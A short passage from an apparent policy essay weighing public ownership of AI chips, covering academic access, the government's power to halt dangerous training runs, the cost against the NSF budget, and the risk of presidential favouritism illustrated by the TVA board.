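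Publicly owned chips could let universities and evaluators study large models without asking a company for access. The government could also stop a dangerous training run on its own machines without going to court. But it would need a great many chips to have much influence over the industry. Matching even a tenth of the $775 billion that the five biggest spenders were expected to invest in 2026 would cost more than eight times the National Science Foundation's annual budget of about $9 billion.

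If the government bought that many chips, it would decide who could use them, and a president might favor allies or cut off critics. The TVA shows how this could happen. The president appoints its directors, and in 2025 Trump fired enough of them to leave the board without a quorum. Dividing the chips among states, universities and allied countries would protect against this, but it may leave no single owner with enough to train a leading model.
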